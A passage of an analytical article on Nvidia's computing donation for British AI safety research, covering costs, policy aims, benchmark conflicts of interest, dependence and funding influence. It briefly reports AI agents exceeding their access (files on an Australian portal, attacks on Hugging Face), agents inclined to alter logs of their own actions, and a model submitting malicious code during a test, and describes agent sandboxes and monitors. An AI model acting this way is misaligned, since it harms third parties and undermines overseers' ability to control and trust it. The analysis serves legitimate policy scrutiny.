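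Larger models would quickly use up the donation. Training a model ten times the size on ten times as much text takes about 100 times the computing. A single matched pair would cost about $8.6 million, or 17% of the yearly total, and each model would still have only 69 billion parameters. To learn whether filtering lasts longer in a model with a trillion parameters, researchers would probably need a developer such as Z.AI to apply filtering to one of its own models.

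## Why the government and Nvidia want this, and the doubts

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, welcomed Nvidia's pledge as a vote of confidence in British AI research. In the statement carried by Times of Oman, he said it would help build a "distinctly British AI future" that is safe and serves people's interests. He said these aims would be "central to the U.K.'s G20 presidency". Britain will chair the G20, a group of the world's major economies, in 2027.

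In its statement, the government commits no public money, names no public body to allocate the computing, and doesn't promise to make up the difference if Nvidia delivers less than it announced. It also doesn't promise Nvidia anything in return, such as chip orders or lighter regulation. "Vote of confidence" may be becoming the government's standard response to such gifts. HM Treasury used the phrase ten days later for the credits that OpenAI and Anthropic promised to the AI Biosecurity Lab.

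The government's financial commitments are separate from Nvidia's pledge. Besides the money for BOLD, SOFAIR and the AI Security Institute, the autumn Budget provided another £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

### Influence through testing

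Britain has no leading AI developer, so the government hopes to gain influence by testing other countries' models and researching how to make them safe. American developers let the AI Security Institute test their models partly because it may find faults they missed. The institute then knows more about those models than most governments do and can use that knowledge to propose technical standards. If enough countries adopt the standards, developers everywhere will have to take them seriously. Universities contribute new testing methods and train people the institute can hire, and Nvidia's computing would help with both.

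Two days before the pledge, in a speech at Imperial titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present to the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them. Narayan argued that the state needs expert institutions as well as laws.

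The AI Security Institute has the expertise, but it lacks the powers of the factory inspectors, who could enter a mill without the owner's consent and act as magistrates. The institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer cooperates, and the September dispute over access showed that the White House can also interfere.

Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but the measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) would not give the institute a right to test models. They include using advanced AI to find weaknesses in government computers, planning for serious incidents involving agents, and considering how organisations should report near misses. Prompt reporting had become a concern. Carrillo (2026) noted in *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* that an OpenAI agent had accessed files on an Australian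 government health statistics portal in June, but OpenAI did not tell Australian officials until September.

Narayan has acknowledged the limits of testing. In late September he told Fortune that countries should "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). According to Stan's summary of the interview, he said that testing AI is not enough (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). Testing can show the British government that a model is dangerous, but it can't stop a foreign developer from releasing it.

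Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, wants an international agreement to fill that gap. In September he offered Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported his view that governments should take the biggest decisions about AI rather than leave them to technology companies. On 30 November he called for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

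- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and people who would misuse it can't get hold of it.

Human control and independent checks depend heavily on the kind of research Nvidia has promised to support. On the day Burnham proposed the compact, the AI Security Institute published a letter saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The institute found no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An international standard can't require a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, so the letter strongly supports the case for more safety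 research, whoever pays for it.

The donation will probably come too late to influence the compact much. The institute plans to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Researchers are unlikely to have received any of Nvidia's computing by that meeting. Even if the first awards came in late January 2027, researchers would have only about ten months before the leaders' summit that November. Their results could be more useful for revising the standards later.

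There may also be no compact to influence. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek article based on reporting by Politico, listed American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). A compact without the United States would have little power over most of the leading developers. British testing would still be useful, because developers and other governments could act on the results voluntarily.

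### What Nvidia gains

Jensen Huang's stated reason for the donation is that AI capability and safety must advance together. In the press release quoted by Carrillo, he called safeguards an "essential engineering challenge". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had instead urged the industry to "slow the pace" of capability gains. Huang may sincerely believe that safety research can keep up, but this is also the most convenient view for a chip company, because it means nobody has to slow down or buy fewer chips.

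Nvidia's main commercial interest is in making AI agents trustworthy enough for companies to use. Agents call their models so often that widespread use would require a huge number of chips. But a bank that has read about agents attacking Hugging Face might reasonably keep them away from its accounts.

The donation would have to change very few such decisions to pay for itself. Nvidia made $50 million of gross profit about every 76 minutes in its latest quarter. A 0.014% increase in its annual sales would therefore cover a year of the donation, even if the computing cost Nvidia the full $50 million.

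Nvidia also benefits when researchers learn to use its systems. Much AI research software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a doctoral student who has used it for years may well want an employer to buy Nvidia chips next. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a British research hub for AI and robotics with the trade association techUK, and the training company QA was to teach developers there. Hills described further courses through Nvidia's Deep Learning Institute. BOLD's agreement with AMD gives Nvidia another reason to be generous, since researchers comfortable with AMD's chips can more easily stop buying Nvidia's.

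The cloud partners would gain some business, but this is probably a minor motive, because the donation would use less than 2% of the GPUs that Nvidia and its partners have planned for Britain.

Goodwill in Britain could be worth more. In Nvidia's account of an event about its 2025 investments, *The UK's 'Goldilocks Moment for AI'*, Huang described Britain as the world's third-largest AI market, with 3,700 companies. Other American companies are competing for a place in that market. Technology Magazine's *AI Investment* reported that Microsoft had committed £22 billion and Google £5 billion, alongside Nvidia's own plans. The government could be a major customer too, because it plans a large expansion of public computing. There is no evidence that ministers offered Nvidia any of that business in exchange for the donation, but a company that hopes to sell to a government has an obvious reason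 to support that government's priorities.

### Testing Nvidia's products with Nvidia's computing

Some of the planned research will develop standard tests that involve Nvidia's OpenShell and Sentry and that other researchers can repeat. OpenShell runs an AI agent in a restricted environment, records its actions and blocks requests that break the operator's rules. Sentry monitors the agent from separate hardware and can isolate it within milliseconds, according to Nvidia.

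Researchers have good reasons to study these tools. Mascellino (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* that more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, were working with the platform that includes the tools. A monitor that agents can't access is also a sensible response to METR's finding that some of OpenAI's agents were inclined to alter the records of their own actions.

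Nvidia also has reason to welcome criticism, because it would much rather learn about the next flaw in its software from a university than from an attack. In 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which lets programs in isolated environments called containers use a GPU. A malicious program could exploit the flaw to escape its container. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory. Now it's building the locks*, pointed out that such a flaw becomes a risk for the whole industry because so many AI systems run on Nvidia's code.

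However, Nvidia would also like its products to score well, and a benchmark can favour a product without anyone falsifying a result. Suppose product A stops 95% of an agent's attempts to break out of its environment but only 10% of its attempts to misuse access it is allowed to have. Product B stops 80% and 60%. The better product then depends on the mixture of attempts in the benchmark:

| Mixture of attempts | Stopped by A | Stopped by B |
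|---|---|---|
| 80% break-outs, 20% misuse of permitted access | 78% | 76% |
| 50% of each | 53% | 70% |

This is a realistic problem for tools that enforce access rules. In the July incident, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project over an internet connection that AISI had deliberately provided. A tool that blocked only forbidden connections would have let the code through. Such a tool could therefore score highly on a benchmark made up mostly of break-outs and still fail to stop the kind of attack that happened in July.

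OpenShell will be easier to study independently than Sentry. OpenShell's code is public and can run on other companies' processors, so researchers can repeat a test without Nvidia's help. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a specialised Nvidia chip. If a benchmark required that chip, fewer laboratories could check the results, and it might be impossible to test competing products.

The researchers could deal with most of this conflict of interest by choosing the attacks and scoring rules before they see any results, testing at least one competing product, and publishing every score. They would also need a rule for disclosing flaws. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives a developer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A similar deadline would give Nvidia time to protect its customers without letting it suppress a finding.

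As of early December, Nvidia had not announced any of these arrangements or any of the protections discussed below. Both would be easiest to agree on now, before researchers begin to rely on the computing.

### Dependence on one supplier

City AM's headline on the pledge included a warning about "foreign dependence". Mark Boost, chief executive of the cloud company Civo, touched on a similar issue in 2025, when the government and Nvidia agreed an earlier package of computing and training. He called it "a real step forward", then discussed Britain's long-term resilience (uktech.news, 2025). Narayan appears to share some of this concern. Ten days after welcoming Nvidia's donation, he said that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas" (HM Treasury).

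One reply is that British researchers already depend on Nvidia. Isambard-AI uses its chips, and refusing the donation would not change that. Researchers can also limit their dependence by writing their software with tools such as PyTorch, which runs on AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. Some code would still need changes, but a group that plans for this from the start will find switching much easier.

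A more serious problem is that the pledge ends in 2031. By then, some groups may have designed their research around free computing and hired people to do that research. Replacing the computing at public expense would be expensive. The government is funding British AI companies and chip design in Edinburgh, but either is very unlikely to produce a substitute for Nvidia's best chips within five years.

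Free computing might also tempt the Treasury to spend less on research. In a 2023 study of 22 American universities, Babina and colleagues found that after sharp cuts in federal funding for particular fields, researchers replaced some of the lost money with private funding. These researchers published less and patented more, and private firms owned more of the patents. British public funding for AI safety is rising, and Nvidia's donation would be a poor reason to stop increasing it.

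Nvidia could make the end of the pledge less abrupt by agreeing to say two years in advance whether it will renew the computing and, if it won't, to reduce it gradually. The government could also promise to keep enough public computing available for the most useful projects to continue.

### Influence over research

Most of the evidence on how industry funding affects research comes from medicine. In a 2017 review of 75 papers, Lundh and colleagues found that studies of drugs and medical devices were 27% more likely to report favourable results, and 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, if the manufacturer had sponsored them. Standard checks for flaws in a study's methods did not explain the difference, so other influences, such as the choice of comparison treatment, may be responsible.

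The effect may be weaker here, because drug companies often help design trials and analyse the results, while Nvidia has promised only computing. The medical evidence is most relevant to the benchmarks of OpenShell and Sentry, which test Nvidia's own products.

The donation is more likely to affect which questions researchers ask. In 2018, Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of corporate influence on research agendas and found that companies tended to favour topics related to products they could sell. Nvidia has already made such a choice by limiting the pledge to the safety and security of agents. The subject is important, but it is also the one most likely to help Nvidia's customers use more computing.

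This choice might leave out research on monitoring AI chips, for example. The Cabinet Office has said Britain could lead in AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems. One possible method is for chips to record the computations they perform, so that inspectors could check whether a developer had kept to an agreement. Nvidia argued publicly in 2025 against building "kill switches" and "backdoors" into chips. A monitoring feature needn't be either, but Nvidia may still dislike research that could lead to new rules for its products. Such research might not qualify for the computing, in which case Nvidia would never have to reject it.

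GPUs also suit some research ideas better than others. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that ideas often succeed because they suit the hardware of their time. Neural networks, for example, advanced quickly once researchers could train them on GPUs. BOLD hopes to replace backpropagation, and SOFAIR wants architectures that run on ordinary hardware. Free GPU time will help most with ideas that already suit GPUs, so the laboratories may need other equipment to test the alternatives fairly.

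Nvidia also has financial ties to companies whose models researchers may criticise. For example, it agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. A researcher who found a serious fault in one of Anthropic's models might worry about losing the next computing award, even if nobody at Nvidia had complained.

An independent panel and an open call for proposals would be the best protection. The panel should publish its criteria, include experts on subjects that Nvidia doesn't work on, and keep Nvidia out of individual decisions. Researchers should also have a written right to publish without the company's approval. British universities commonly insist on this right in research contracts, though they often let a sponsor request a short delay to protect confidential information. Small non-profits may have less power to negotiate, so they would benefit most if Nvidia's terms gave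 every recipient this right.

### Computing without salaries

The donation doesn't cover salaries, so someone else has to pay the people who use the computing, and how many are needed depends on the work. If each researcher used $200,000 of computing a year, Nvidia's annual donation would supply 250 researchers. Assuming £100,000 each for salary and overheads, they would cost £25 million a year. BOLD and SOFAIR together will get at most £10 million a year of public money, and much of their work has little to do with agent safety.

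If each researcher used $1 million of computing instead, 50 would be enough, at a cost of £5 million. Whoever allocates the computing may therefore be tempted to favour large training runs, which use up the hours with fewer people. But reading agents' records to work out why the agents misbehaved can take a lot of a researcher's time and relatively little computing, so that kind of work could be neglected if there is too little money for salaries.

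Many researchers who could use the computing already have salaries, and free GPU time removes an obstacle for them. Universities or charities may also find it easier to fund a post when the computing is already paid for, and the AI Security Institute's grants could pay for some posts too. The government could make the donation considerably more useful by setting aside money for researchers and engineers whose projects win computing. If the same panel judged both requests, applicants wouldn't win one and then fail to get the other.

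### Whether Nvidia has to deliver

Nvidia made its promise in a press release and hasn't published a contract. Under English law, a promise to make a gift is generally unenforceable unless it is made in a deed (a formal legal document) or the recipient gives something in return. Private agreements with the universities might be binding, but nobody has announced any. The wider research community isn't an organisation, so it couldn't sign one.

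By openly breaking its promise, Nvidia would save a sum that is trivial to the company and embarrass itself in a country where it hopes to sell many more chips. Slow or stingy delivery is more likely. If Nvidia opened applications late, let unused hours expire, or valued each hour at a high advertised price, it could claim to have given $250 million while researchers received much less than they expected. Changes in management could add to this risk, since Huang made the promise and Colette Kress was running the company by November.

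A deed between Nvidia and a public body such as UKRI would largely solve the problem. It should specify a minimum number of GPU-hours each year on chips of a stated performance, rather than a sum in dollars. If Nvidia doesn't want to be legally bound for five years, it could at least publish the hours delivered each year, so researchers and journalists could notice a shortfall.

### Publicity

The pledge is good publicity for Nvidia. It came when British newspapers were already writing about AI safety, in the same week as Narayan's speech and the American decision to restore AISI's access to unreleased models. A trend.at article also mistakenly suggested that Nvidia was supporting AISI, which shows how easily a donor can benefit from the institute's reputation.

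This matters less for the research than the other doubts do, because an hour on a GPU is equally useful whatever the donor's motive. The effect on policy is a greater concern. Governments may soon discuss rules for data centres, chip exports or the monitoring of large training runs, and Nvidia has a large financial interest in all of them. Ministers who have praised its generosity might give its objections more weight, and academics who depend on its computing might be slower to disagree with the company in public.

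Researchers who advise the government on those rules should therefore declare any computing they have received from Nvidia, as they would declare a grant. Ministers should also disclose their meetings with the company about the pledge. Neither step would cost much or require Nvidia's agreement.
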